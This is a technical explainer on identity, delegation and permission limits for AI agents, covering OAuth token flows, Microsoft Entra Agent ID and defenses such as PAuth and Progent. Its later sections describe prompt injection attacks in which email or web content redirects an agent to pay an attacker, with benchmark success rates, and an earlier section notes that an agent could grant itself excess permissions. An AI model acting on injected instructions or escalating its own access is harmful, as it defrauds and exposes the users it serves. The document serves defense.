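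The sample identifier ends in `/agent/7f3d9a2e`, which is deliberately meaningless. Renaming the agent must not change the identifier, the platform must never reassign it, and services must not infer rights from parts of it. `ana-finance` would be a poor choice because it would mislead anyone reading the log if Ben took over the agent, and a careless developer might write a rule that grants access to anything with "finance" in its name.

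The convenience comes from the document service accepting agents it has never encountered, so anyone who stole the platform's signing key could invent an agent and assign it any role. Carleton limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer, and lists the platform's central role among the security questions he has yet to write up. Most of the draft consists of placeholders, and he notes that it does not represent a position of Anthropic, where he works. The draft also covers only agents acting for themselves. Ana's agent acts for her, so it would need a further standard that also identifies her.

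Carleton doesn't say how many customers share one credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures on shared keys, but these are less reliable than their decimal places imply, because they come from another publication and Otsuka and colleagues don't report who answered or how the survey worded its questions. The figures fit what NIST heard from practitioners, but they can't be used to track progress from year to year. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis that counted 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems. It covered 27 million identities of software in general, so it doesn't show how many agents there are.

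### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, has a directory of an organization's users, groups and applications. Its Agent ID feature, now generally available, gives agents their own kind of account. Microsoft also provides instructions for using Agent ID with agents that run elsewhere, such as on Amazon's cloud. Agent ID splits what looks like one identity into several objects. Compass Security, a Swiss security testing company, worked out which of these objects hold credentials and which hold permissions.

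| Object | What it is | Holds credentials | Holds permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Template for one kind of agent | Yes | Defines which permissions its agents may inherit |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's record in one organization | No | Holds permissions for agents to inherit |
| Agent identity | The main account of an individual agent | No | Yes, assigned directly or inherited |
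| Agent user | Optional second account, similar to an employee's | No | Yes, much like an employee's account |

Ana's company could create a blueprint called "invoice assistant" and a separate agent identity for each analyst. When Ana's agent needs access, the blueprint's credential is used to obtain a token for her agent's identity. The agent then exchanges that token for an access token. An administrator can tell her agent from Carl's in the log and give them different permissions.

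The agents still share the blueprint's credential. Anyone who steals it could obtain tokens for every agent created from that blueprint, so the separate names protect the company less than they seem to. For this credential, Microsoft accepts certificates and credentials from other identity systems, but also client secrets, which are essentially passwords for software. Kasselman and colleagues tell developers to avoid long-lived secrets of this kind.

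A software vendor can also offer one blueprint to many organizations. The vendor keeps the credential in its own directory, while the agents and their permissions are in each customer's directory. Compass found that anyone who holds the credential can create new agents in the customer's directory, and that these agents can inherit permissions the customer has approved. A customer that approves the blueprint therefore relies on the vendor's security for as long as the approval lasts.

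Inherited permissions are easy to miss because they don't appear when someone looks up the agent identity. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and an administrator has approved it for the blueprint principal. To find out what Ana's agent can do, an administrator has to check the blueprint, the blueprint principal and the agent identity. An administrator who checks only the agent identity may conclude that the agent has no permissions.

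### What Compass Security's tests found

In tests published in June 2026, Compass Security checked Microsoft's block on high-risk permissions by trying to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed the other 944.

Many of the 944 permissions are harmless, so allowing a high share of them is not a failure in itself. But six of the allowed permissions are worrying because Compass classes them as dangerous. All six are application permissions that could help an attacker gain control of the organization's whole directory. At least one has much the same effect as a permission that Microsoft blocks.

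Compass also tested who can change the agents themselves, in roughly 460 tests with different roles and permissions. Of the attempted changes, 60 succeeded. Two long-standing administrator roles for applications had no control over agents, which is reassuring for companies that have assigned those roles widely. But the owner of a blueprint could make every change Compass tried on it, including adding a new credential. An agent's sponsor, the person who answers for it, could only add more sponsors.

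Several of the six permissions let their holder change who has which rights, the type of right that Ana's company keeps out of P(t). An agent with one of these permissions could give itself more access than any user it serves. The owner of its blueprint could do the same by signing in as the agent. An ordinary employee who owns a blueprint may therefore have far more power than one would expect from the company's list of administrators.

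Microsoft's block list is a poor substitute for P(t). A company that wants the rule to hold has to write its own, much shorter list of the permissions each agent may have, and check inherited permissions against it too. For an agent like Ana's, the list can usually leave out application permissions. With delegated permissions, a user has to sign in before the agent identity can act for her, so the blueprint's credential alone is not enough.

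Microsoft's overview of the general release describes new policies for blocking risky agents and automatic steps for when a sponsor leaves, but it mentions no change to the blocked permissions. Microsoft can change the list at any time, so administrators should test in their own directory whether the six permissions are still available.

### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST regards OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards as the foundation for agent identity but accepts that they will have to develop. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, a co-author of AIMS, argues that the industry has the parts but has lacked a plan for putting them together, which he calls an "assembly gap". He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' software sign in with workload identities instead of static keys. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE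 and OAuth together in production.

These deployments are good evidence that software can prove what it is without a stored key, but they are weaker evidence about agents like Ana's. When a program signs in to OpenAI to use a model, a customer's software is calling a supplier, and no third party needs to know which person it is acting for. Lombardo concedes some gaps. For example, the existing method for getting a user's approval works poorly when the agent needs approval halfway through a task. He and others are writing extensions for these cases.

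Otsuka and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that agents need an identity infrastructure designed from first principles. Unlike a person, an agent has no single, lasting body and no legal rights or duties, and anyone with access to its files can copy it. Its instructions can change overnight, and it may respond differently to the same request at different times. So even if an agent proves its identity perfectly, it may do something it was never meant to do a moment later.

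All of this is true, but much of it also applies to people. Ana's staff badge lets the company apply the right permissions and find out afterwards who was in the building, but it doesn't predict what she will do there. Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as an ongoing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. By that definition, no sign-in method could be enough, because identity includes monitoring behavior. Someone who defines identity more narrowly can agree with them about the risks and still think SPIFFE identifies agents well.

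Their comparison is stronger for change over time. An employer who has worked with Ana for five years can expect her to behave much the same next month. If a supplier replaces the model behind her agent in May, the tests the company ran in March may no longer be a good guide to the agent's behavior, even though its name and key are unchanged. One framework that Otsuka and colleagues discuss would include a fingerprint of the model and software in the identity, so that changing either invalidates the identity. That would reveal the replacement, but each routine update would also leave the agent with a new identity and no grants.

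AIMS allows a less disruptive approach, in which the identifier stays fixed and the issuer checks the software version at every renewal. This works for software the company runs itself. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the company can't inspect it and has to trust the version the supplier reports.

Otsuka and colleagues also faulted AIMS for leaving its threat analysis unfinished. They were reviewing the first version in April, when the security section contained only a note that someone still had to write it. The July version fills in that section, though mostly with references to the security advice for the standards AIMS combines. They also praised the draft's special credentials that bind an agent to its owner, but the July version no longer has them and identifies the user in the access token instead.

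The case for new work is strongest when agents cross company boundaries. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in August, accepts that existing methods are enough to answer some questions within one trust domain. But it argues that none of them lets a service at another company determine who is acting, for which person, with what authority and through which intermediaries, unless it contacts the company where the request began. It proposes more work within WIMSE, which is closer to Lombardo's position than to starting again.

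Practical trials could settle some of this. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with companies to build demonstrations of security methods, proposed a project on agent identity in the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Comments closed on 2 April. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), links to a summary of the comments and still invites feedback. The center is still deciding whether a demonstration is the best way to help, so it doesn't yet have a tested design for companies to copy.

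### Why consumer agents are harder to identify

Ana's employer chooses which agents to allow, runs many of them on its own machines and keeps a directory of its staff. Her bank has none of these advantages when a customer's personal agent contacts it. The agent may run on the customer's laptop, which the bank can't examine the way SPIRE examines a company server. The bank also has no reason to trust an identifier that the customer's software made up for itself.

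Carleton's method would not help much either, because it depends on an administrator at the customer's organization to set up trust in the platform, and a private person has no administrator. A large AI company could sign requests from the agents it hosts, and a bank could accept its signature. The bank would then know which company's platform the request came from, but not whether the agent works for the account holder. Agents that people install on their own computers would have nobody to sign their requests.

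An agent can also publish a description of itself. Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses an "agent card", a file that lists an agent's name, skills and sign-in requirements. The publisher can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no outside party confirms the contents are true, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

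NIST mentions that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on agent credentials bound to users' identities, but describes the work as still at an early stage. Until something like that is widely available, the bank's best evidence comes from the customer, who can sign in to the bank directly and approve the agent. Her approval at least connects one piece of software to one account, even if the bank knows little else about the software.

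## How a user's access is delegated to an agent, step by step

A customer who signs in to her bank to approve an agent usually goes through OAuth's authorization code flow, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend whenever a user delegates access to an agent. The user and the agent authenticate to the authorization server separately, so neither has to give the other a password or key.

### The authorization code flow

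Suppose Ana is setting up her agent to pay invoices at work. In OAuth, the agent is the client, the software that requests access.

1. The agent program opens a page of the company's authorization server in Ana's browser. The request contains the agent's client ID, the scopes it wants, the address to return her to, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of a random secret that the program has just generated.
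2. Ana signs in on that page, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing. The agent never sees her credentials.
3. The server shows her which client wants which scopes, and she approves the request.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, which expires quickly and works only once.
5. The agent sends the code and the random secret directly to the server. It also authenticates itself with its own short-lived credential.
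6. The server checks all three, then returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
7. The agent sends the access token to the payment service with a request to pay an invoice.
8. The payment service checks the token, and what Ana and the agent may do, before it pays.

In step 4, the server sends a code instead of the token because the message passes through Ana's browser, where other software might copy it. A thief who copies the code would still need the random secret and the agent's credential to get the token. The secret is part of an OAuth extension called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which South reports is mandatory in the Model Context Protocol.

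Ana's approval in step 3 means little if the name on the screen is false. To make connecting easy, the Model Context Protocol let any program register itself with a service and receive a client ID automatically. South warns that this creates clients with no link to an accountable developer or company, so a fraudster could presumably register one called "Invoice Assistant". Alternatively, the client ID can be a web address where the operator publishes the client's details for the authorization server to fetch. Ana can then check the domain name, but she still has to know which domain is the right one.

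### Inside the access token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed pieces of text that hold a list of facts, called claims. Decoded, the main claims in a token for Ana's agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://company.example/agents/ana-finance",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/ana-finance" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
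  "scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
  "exp": 1780322400
}
```

- `sub`, the subject, is the user on whose behalf the agent acts.
- `client_id` is the client that requested the token.
- `act`, the actor, is the party acting for the user.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that should accept the token. If someone sends this token to the calendar service, that service should reject it.
- `scope` lists the bundles of rights that Ana approved. `payments.create` doesn't contain her €500 limit, which needs a finer-grained grant.
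- `exp` is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token expires at 14:00 UTC on 1 June 2026.

The actor and the client are the same here because the agent requested the token itself. If Ana used the agent through a chat app that hosts several agents, `client_id` could identify the app and `act` could identify the agent. The basic flow doesn't require `act`, and Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent through `client_id`.

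The payment service can verify a JWT's signature without contacting the authorization server. Other tokens contain nothing the service can interpret, so it has to query the authorization server to find out what they stand for and whether they are still active. The query takes longer, but it detects cancelled tokens. A service that only verifies signatures may accept a cancelled JWT until it expires.

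### Where each limit applies

Neither method checks whether Ana may still pay invoices. On 1 June she changed jobs and lost that right, but her grant didn't change, so at 13:00 the authorization server could still have issued the token above with `payments.create` in it. The payment service should refuse the payment even though the token is authentic and hasn't expired. To do that, it has to use Ana's identifier in `sub` to look up her current rights.

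The three terms of the effective-rights formula enter the process at different steps. The grant, G(t), comes from Ana's approval in step 3 and reaches the service as the token's scopes. The authorization server can apply the company's limits on the agent, P(t), by refusing a scope in step 1 or leaving it out in step 6, and the service can apply them again in step 8. The service has to check Ana's own rights, U(t), in step 8 because they may change after the authorization server issues the token, and that server usually doesn't know which particular files or invoices she can open.

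Three actions in the earlier list of Ana's rights are each blocked by only one limit, so each shows what would happen if nobody applied that limit.

| Limit nobody applies | Effective rights become | What Ana's agent could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's current rights, U(t) | G(t) ∩ P(t) | Open the payroll file |
| Ana's grant, G(t) | U(t) ∩ P(t) | Permanently delete her mail |
| The company's limits on the agent, P(t) | U(t) ∩ G(t) | Share the budget file |

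Only the first omission breaks the rule that an agent's rights stay within its user's. It is also an easy mistake to make, because a service that verifies the signature, audience, expiry time and scope will pass every test in which the user has the rights she approved. The mistake shows up only when a user grants a right she doesn't have, or later loses one she granted.

### Exchanging one token for another

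Sometimes the agent already has a token for Ana, but for the wrong service. Suppose she signs in to a chat app and asks the agent there whether the company has paid a supplier. The app's token has the chat system as its audience, so the payment service won't accept it. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets the agent exchange that token for one the payment service accepts, without Ana having to sign in again.

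The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. It can also specify the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token. When the agent has sent both tokens, the new one can identify Ana in `sub` and the agent in `act`, which is delegation. If the agent sends only the subject token, Jones and colleagues classify the result as impersonation, because the server cannot identify a separate actor.

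Ana's agent tries to pay a €1,500 invoice on her behalf. Ana may pay up to €2,000 herself, but she has authorized the agent to pay only up to €500, and the company allows it up to €1,000. If the token identifies only Ana, the payment service applies her €2,000 limit and pays the invoice. It can't apply the agent's limits because the request appears to come from Ana. If the token also identifies the agent in `act`, the service can look up the agent's limits and refuse.

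If a token identifies only the user, the company therefore has to apply P(t) before the authorization server issues the token, by leaving out any scope the agent shouldn't have. This can block a whole category of action, such as sharing files, but it can't limit an amount of money unless the token has a way to express the amount.

Jones and colleagues point out several ways in which an exchange can give away too much:

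- If the server doesn't authenticate whoever requests the exchange, a thief can turn one stolen token into tokens for other services.
- Scopes multiply across services. A request for "read" and "write" at both the mail service and the payment service asks for all four combinations.
- The new token isn't tied to the old one. Cancelling the token that Ana's chat app received doesn't by itself cancel the one the agent got in exchange.

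The optional `may_act` claim in Ana's token identifies a party that may act for her. The server can then refuse the exchange if any other agent presents her token as the subject token. Without this claim, the server has to keep its own record of which agents may act for which users.

The `act` claim can also hold earlier actors to record a chain of agents, though services may handle it differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. A company that controls its own authorization server and services can choose one format, but an outside service that accepts tokens from many companies can't rely on finding the agent in the same place in every token.

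### Putting the agent on the consent screen

Token exchange starts with a token for the user and doesn't specify how anyone obtained it or whether Ana agreed to this particular agent. The ordinary consent screen may not establish her agreement either. If a chat app hosts twenty agents and is itself the OAuth client, the screen shows Ana the app's name, and she approves access to her mail without learning which agent will use it.

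*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes that the app include the agent's identifier in the request, in a field called `requested_actor`. The consent screen should show the app, the agent and the scopes. The server ties the authorization code to the agent that Ana approved. When the app redeems the code, it has to include a token that authenticates the same agent, so it can't use Ana's approval of the invoice agent for the travel agent. The resulting access token must contain the agent in `act`, alongside the user and the app.

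The process can begin when a service refuses a request. Suppose the agent can read Ana's calendar and tries to change an appointment for the first time. The calendar service returns an error because the token lacks the necessary scope, and the app sends Ana to the consent screen. She can see why the agent needs this permission, so the decision is easier than judging a long list of permissions on the first day.

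The draft makes the consent screen optional ("MAY"), so a server could follow it without asking Ana anything. The draft also has the app request the access token and call the service itself, so the app handles both the agent's token and Ana's access. An attacker who took over the app could use the two together. In the first version, from May 2025, Senarath described the agent redeeming the code through a new type of OAuth request. By August the draft used the existing type, which is easier for current authorization servers to support.

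Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired on 26 February 2026, and no IETF working group had adopted it. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), a similar proposal, expired in April 2026. Any draft expires after six months without a new version, so expiry doesn't mean that anyone rejected the ideas. South's white paper had called this kind of flow the "foundational pattern" for moving from impersonation to delegation, although Dissanayaka co-wrote both the white paper and the draft.

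More recent drafts rely on existing parts of OAuth. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, August 2026) identifies each copy of an agent as a client and handles user consent without defining new claims. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group has adopted, also makes the agent the client. If every agent has its own client ID, the standard consent screen already shows the agent, so there is little need for `requested_actor`. The screen still doesn't identify the agent when an app hosts many agents under one client ID.

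An earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025), gives the user a larger role. It suggests three tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation token that the user signs herself. The delegation token refers to the other two and can set out the agent's goal, its limits and an expiry time.

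Like the paper, later designs build on OAuth and identify the user and the agent separately. It is hard to say how much the paper influenced them, because Jones and colleagues had already defined `act`. The designs described here don't use the user's signature. In each of them, the authorization server signs the token, so Ana doesn't need her own signing key, but the payment service has to rely on the server for confirmation that she agreed.

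### Microsoft's two tokens

Microsoft Entra has its own token exchange for agents, in which each agent identity belongs to a blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent gets access on behalf of a signed-in user. Ana first signs in to an app, which receives a token called Tc and passes it to the blueprint. The blueprint then presents its own credential to Entra, specifies which of its agents will act, and receives a second token, T1. Finally, the agent identity sends both tokens to Entra and requests access to, for example, Ana's mailbox.

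| | Tc | T1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Ana has signed in | The blueprint vouches for this agent |
| Audience | The blueprint | Entra's token exchange service |
| What Entra checks | The audience is the blueprint's client ID | The blueprint requested it, and it refers to the agent now making the request |

If the checks succeed, Entra returns a third token, which the agent sends to the mail service.

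The check on Tc stops the blueprint from using a token that Ana's app obtained for something else. For example, if a badly written app sends the agent a token meant for Microsoft Graph, the interface to mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365, Entra rejects the exchange. The checks on T1 stop an agent that belongs to one blueprint from using another blueprint's proof. Because both tokens must be tied to the same blueprint, an attacker can't combine Ana's token from one system with an agent from another.

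None of these checks ties Ana's sign-in to her agent. Tc is issued for the blueprint, whose software selects the agent identity that will use it. If Ana's and Carl's agents share a blueprint, a bug in that software could pair Ana's token with Carl's agent. This pairing would pass the documented checks, and the log would show Carl's agent reading Ana's mail. The blueprint's software therefore has to track which agent belongs to which user.

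Developers have had trouble finding out what the checks were. Entradiff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected its description of them in August. The earlier text listed the blueprint as the audience of both tokens, which was wrong for T1. Microsoft recommends using its libraries because writing the exchange by hand is "complex and error-prone".

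The agent identity requests the final token under its own client ID, so Entra can identify both the agent and the user it is acting for. In Jones and colleagues' terms, this is delegation as long as the mail service also receives both identities. Microsoft's wording doesn't quite match those terms. In its instructions for Agent 365, a set of tools for workplace agents, Microsoft writes that the agent performs actions "as if the user is performing them", which sounds like impersonation.

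### When an administrator approves for everyone

Ana never sees a consent screen from her agent in this exchange because Microsoft doesn't let agent identities open one, and attempts produce an error. An administrator has to approve the delegated permissions on the blueprint in advance, and the agents inherit them.

Once the developer has listed a service as inheritable and the administrator has approved permissions for it, every current and future agent of that blueprint in the organization gets those permissions, according to Microsoft. The developer can't choose which individual permissions agents inherit. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* lists only two options for a service's delegated permissions, "all allowed" or "none", with a separate choice for its application permissions.

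This makes it easy to give agents more access than anyone intended. Microsoft Graph counts as a single service. Suppose the finance blueprint lets agents inherit all delegated Graph permissions, and the administrator has approved reading mail. One team then wants its agents to edit files, so the administrator approves that on the blueprint. Every other finance agent can now edit its user's files. When Entra issues a token, it also combines the permissions an agent requests with those it inherits, so an agent that requests only mail access may receive file access as well.

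Administrators may not notice these inherited permissions, and Semperis' *Exploring the Microsoft Graph data model* warns that audit tools may miss them too if the tools don't account for inheritance. An app can also ask the administrator for another permission after installation. If that permission is for a service on the inheritance list, agents inherit it even though it wasn't among the permissions the administrator first reviewed.

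The agent still can't exceed Ana's rights, because it needs a token from her sign-in and the mail service still checks what she may do. But G(t) no longer reflects her choice. Ana had decided not to let her agent permanently delete mail. If the administrator approves deletion for all finance agents, her agent gets that right too, and she is neither asked nor notified during the exchange. The access is called "delegated" here because it depends on a user, even if that user didn't grant it.

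Employers have a reasonable case for approving access centrally. Ana's employer owns the mailbox and the invoices, and one administrator who reads a list carefully may decide better than four hundred analysts who each click "approve". South argues that central approval spares users a stream of requests that they would soon accept without reading. But Ana knows things the administrator doesn't, such as that her mailbox holds a confidential complaint about a colleague. Central approval also makes it harder to hold her responsible for what the agent does, because a log entry with her name isn't evidence that she agreed to that kind of action.

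A company can give her back some of that choice. If the developer leaves a service off the inheritance list, an administrator has to approve its permissions for each agent separately and can ask the user first. Microsoft suggests this for highly privileged agents, though it would also suit mail deletion. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), a July draft, goes further by listing evidence of the user's consent among the elements that an authorization system for agents should combine.

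### Working while the user is away

Ana wants her agent to sort mail at three in the morning, when she is signed out, so it needs a refresh token. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue refresh tokens in most exchanges, because the usual purpose is to swap one temporary credential for another, but they make an exception for software that has to keep working when the user is absent. Microsoft supports refresh tokens for agents for the same reason.

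The server should require more than the refresh token itself, in case someone steals it. In Microsoft's version, the agent identity sends a T1 token along with the refresh token. Someone who copies only the refresh token from a backup can't use it, because getting a T1 requires the blueprint's credential. Kumar's draft also covers rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token each time the agent uses it. If a thief and the agent both use the same token, the server can tell from the second attempt that somebody has copied it.

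At each renewal, the authorization server can also check that Ana's account is still active and that the company still allows the agent. The mail service must still check her rights to particular messages and folders. Ana isn't present at the renewal, so nobody can check whether she still wants the agent to do this work, which she may have approved eight months ago and forgotten.

For scheduled work, the agent can instead act under its own identity, which Microsoft recommends for background processing that needs no user. For example, it could send a weekly reminder about unpaid invoices from its own mailbox without any of Ana's rights, but it would still need delegated access to sort her mail.

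### Agents that use the user's browser

Agents that click through web pages where the user has already signed in skip the whole process. South gives OpenAI's Operator as an example. When Ana signs in to a website, the site typically gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. If an agent then clicks a button in that browser, the site receives the same cookie and treats the click as hers.

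The agent has no token of its own, so the website has no scope, client ID or actor to check. G(t) and P(t) drop out of the formula, leaving E(t) = U(t) for every site where Ana is signed in. An agent she asked to download one invoice could permanently delete her mail, share the budget file and pay a supplier €2,000. It could also open her private email or her bank account in another tab, if she is signed in there.

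This still satisfies the rule that the agent's rights stay within its user's, and in one respect it does so better than a token. When the company removes Ana's right to pay invoices, the agent loses it at the same moment she does, if the website checks her rights on each request. But security depends on the agent doing only what she meant. If a supplier's web page contains a prompt injection, the attacker can try anything that Ana could do in that browser.

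The agent's developer can add limits inside the agent program, for example by letting it visit only certain web addresses. South and colleagues consider such limits too coarse, and point out that the website receives no information about them. On many sites, a user reads and pays an invoice at the same address, so an address limit can't allow one without the other. Ana can restrict the agent further by giving it a separate browser profile signed in only to the sites it needs, or a separate account with fewer rights where a site offers one. A bank can also ask her to confirm each payment on her phone, which the agent can't do by clicking in the browser.

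Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an agent's platform would sign each web request so that websites could recognize the agent. South reports that the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Vercel are working on it with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents. A bank that recognized an agent this way could apply its own limits, such as blocking transfers to new payees. It still wouldn't know what Ana had approved, because the signature identifies the platform and contains no grant from her. Operators may also hesitate to sign requests, because many websites block automated visitors and might turn away an identified agent that they would have let in as Ana.

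## Limiting what the agent is granted, and asking for approval

A service can learn more about Ana's wishes from a token with scopes than from a signed web request, but often not much more. Suppose that in May, while she can still pay invoices, she asks her agent to pay a €180 electricity bill by Friday. The `payments.create` scope in the agent's token doesn't specify the electricity company, the amount or the date.

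*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth scopes cover operators, so the bank can ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, and she has to say yes or give up on the task. In the paper's tests, a simulated agent kept the right operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and every such call passed the scope check.

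A service could define narrower scopes, such as one for payments up to €500, but an agent told to pay €180 could still pay €499 to somebody else. Preventing this with scopes alone would take a separate scope for every combination of payee, amount and date.

### One request, written two ways

As a scope, the agent's request for access is a single line:

```text
scope=payments.create
```

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension from 2023, let the agent describe the payment itself. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define a parameter called `authorization_details` for this purpose. Its value is a list of structured objects:

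```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "instructedAmount": { "amount": "180.00", "currency": "EUR" },
    "creditorName": "City Electricity",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE89370400440532013000" },
    "latestDate": "2026-05-15"
  }
]
```

The `type` determines which other fields the service expects. Whoever defines a type chooses its fields, so Ana's company could add `latestDate`, or a maximum amount for her standing €500 limit. The agent sends the list at the start of the authorization code flow. The consent screen can then show Ana the payee and the amount, and the payment service can compare the actual payment with what she approved. The service also has to record that the agent has used the approval, or the agent could pay the same bill twice before the token expires.

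RAR works best between parties that have agreed on the fields in advance. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard has no way for a service to describe its types to a new client, so an agent that contacts an unfamiliar bank can't find out what to put in the request. Zehavi's draft would let the agent look up the types and get a useful error when it has left something out.

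Kasselman and colleagues tell agents to request only the minimum scopes and details a task needs, but some tasks have more than one minimum. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For roughly 30% to 33% of Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of Google tasks, several permissions were each sufficient, and each allowed operations that the others didn't. Software can't choose among them by picking the narrowest, and the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Ana might prefer an agent that can see all her calendars to one that can see her contacts, even if either would do for booking a meeting.

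### Grants for a single task

A detailed grant works well for paying one bill but less well for a longer task, because some values aren't known yet when the user gives her approval. Sharma and colleagues use the example of paying a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Nobody can write the amount into a request until Citi reports the balance. If the agent instead asks for approval at each step, the user has to check intermediate figures she never specified.

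Their alternative, called PAuth, treats the task itself as the authorization:

1. The user submits the task, and each service involved receives it.
2. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into the call it should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
3. Citi returns the balance, say $400, in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from.
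4. Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user.

With PAuth, the agent keeps no permissions after the task ends. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 manipulated calls, but Sharma and colleagues built both the system and the test set. They also assume that the user has reviewed her instruction and that it has only one meaning. Every service would also need a language model that translates instructions correctly.

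People often give agents vaguer instructions than that, which is riskier. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own prompt injections, attacked an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on banking tasks that left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% on fully specified tasks. If Ana asks her agent to "do whatever the supplier needs", a service cannot derive a particular payment from her words, and the supplier's email determines it instead.

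### A policy check before each tool call

An organization can also restrict an agent without changing any outside service, by placing a program between the agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built such a program. It has two inputs, the current policy and the tool call that the model wants to make. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For Ana's bill, it might contain these two, in simplified notation:

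```text
allow read_mail       when sender == "billing@electricity.example"
allow create_payment  when amount <= 180 and iban == "DE89370400440532013000"
```

The program looks up the rules for the requested tool and applies any "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. If a rule allows the call, the call goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the program stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error so that the agent can try something else. The program blocks any call that matches no rule. No language model takes part in this check, so an injected instruction can't override it.

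Writing a policy for every task by hand would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft the first one from the user's request. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. To control these, Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval.

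Suppose the first policy lets Ana's agent read the electricity company's email and nothing more. After reading the bill, the agent needs the payment rule. Adding that rule expands the policy, so Progent asks Ana to approve it. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward her inbox, a rule allowing that would be an expansion too. The solver can't determine which expansion Ana wants. It only ensures that neither takes effect without approval, so the outcome depends on who or what approves expansions.

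### What restriction achieves in experiments

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated services and hides an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, ASB. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tests a different method on part of AgentDojo. Each agent ran in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically proven security properties, and could call only the functions it had a capability for.

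| Study | What the system restricts | Test and agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tools and their arguments | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Shi and colleagues | Tools and their arguments | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| Alhindi | Whole functions | AgentDojo banking and Slack tasks, GPT-4o mini | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |

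Every attack that still succeeded in Alhindi's restricted setup used only functions that the user's task needed. About half used `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to pay the attacker. A rule about the recipient could have stopped those payments. Shi and colleagues found that a simpler defense, which removed whole tools regardless of their arguments, let through more attacks than Progent, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

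Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, as malicious code inside the agent might. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%. This is a harder test than prompt injection, because a fooled model often fails to carry out the attack properly.

The fall in completed tasks from 68% to 58% was not statistically significant. With only 37 tasks, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline, so it would be unwise to assume that the restriction has no effect on task completion. Alhindi gave each agent exactly the functions in the benchmark's model solution. An administrator who must choose permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

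The Progent figures come from tests where the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded. The first policy, with no later updates, cut successful attacks to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the protection came from reading the user's request before the agent had read anything else.

Newer models resist these particular attacks better even without added defenses, so the starting rates of 40% to 70% are out of date. *AutoDojo* found that the standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding a filter for detecting injected text brought this to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the attacks AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Restricting permissions looks like a better tradeoff than that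 filter, although the studies used different models and attacks.

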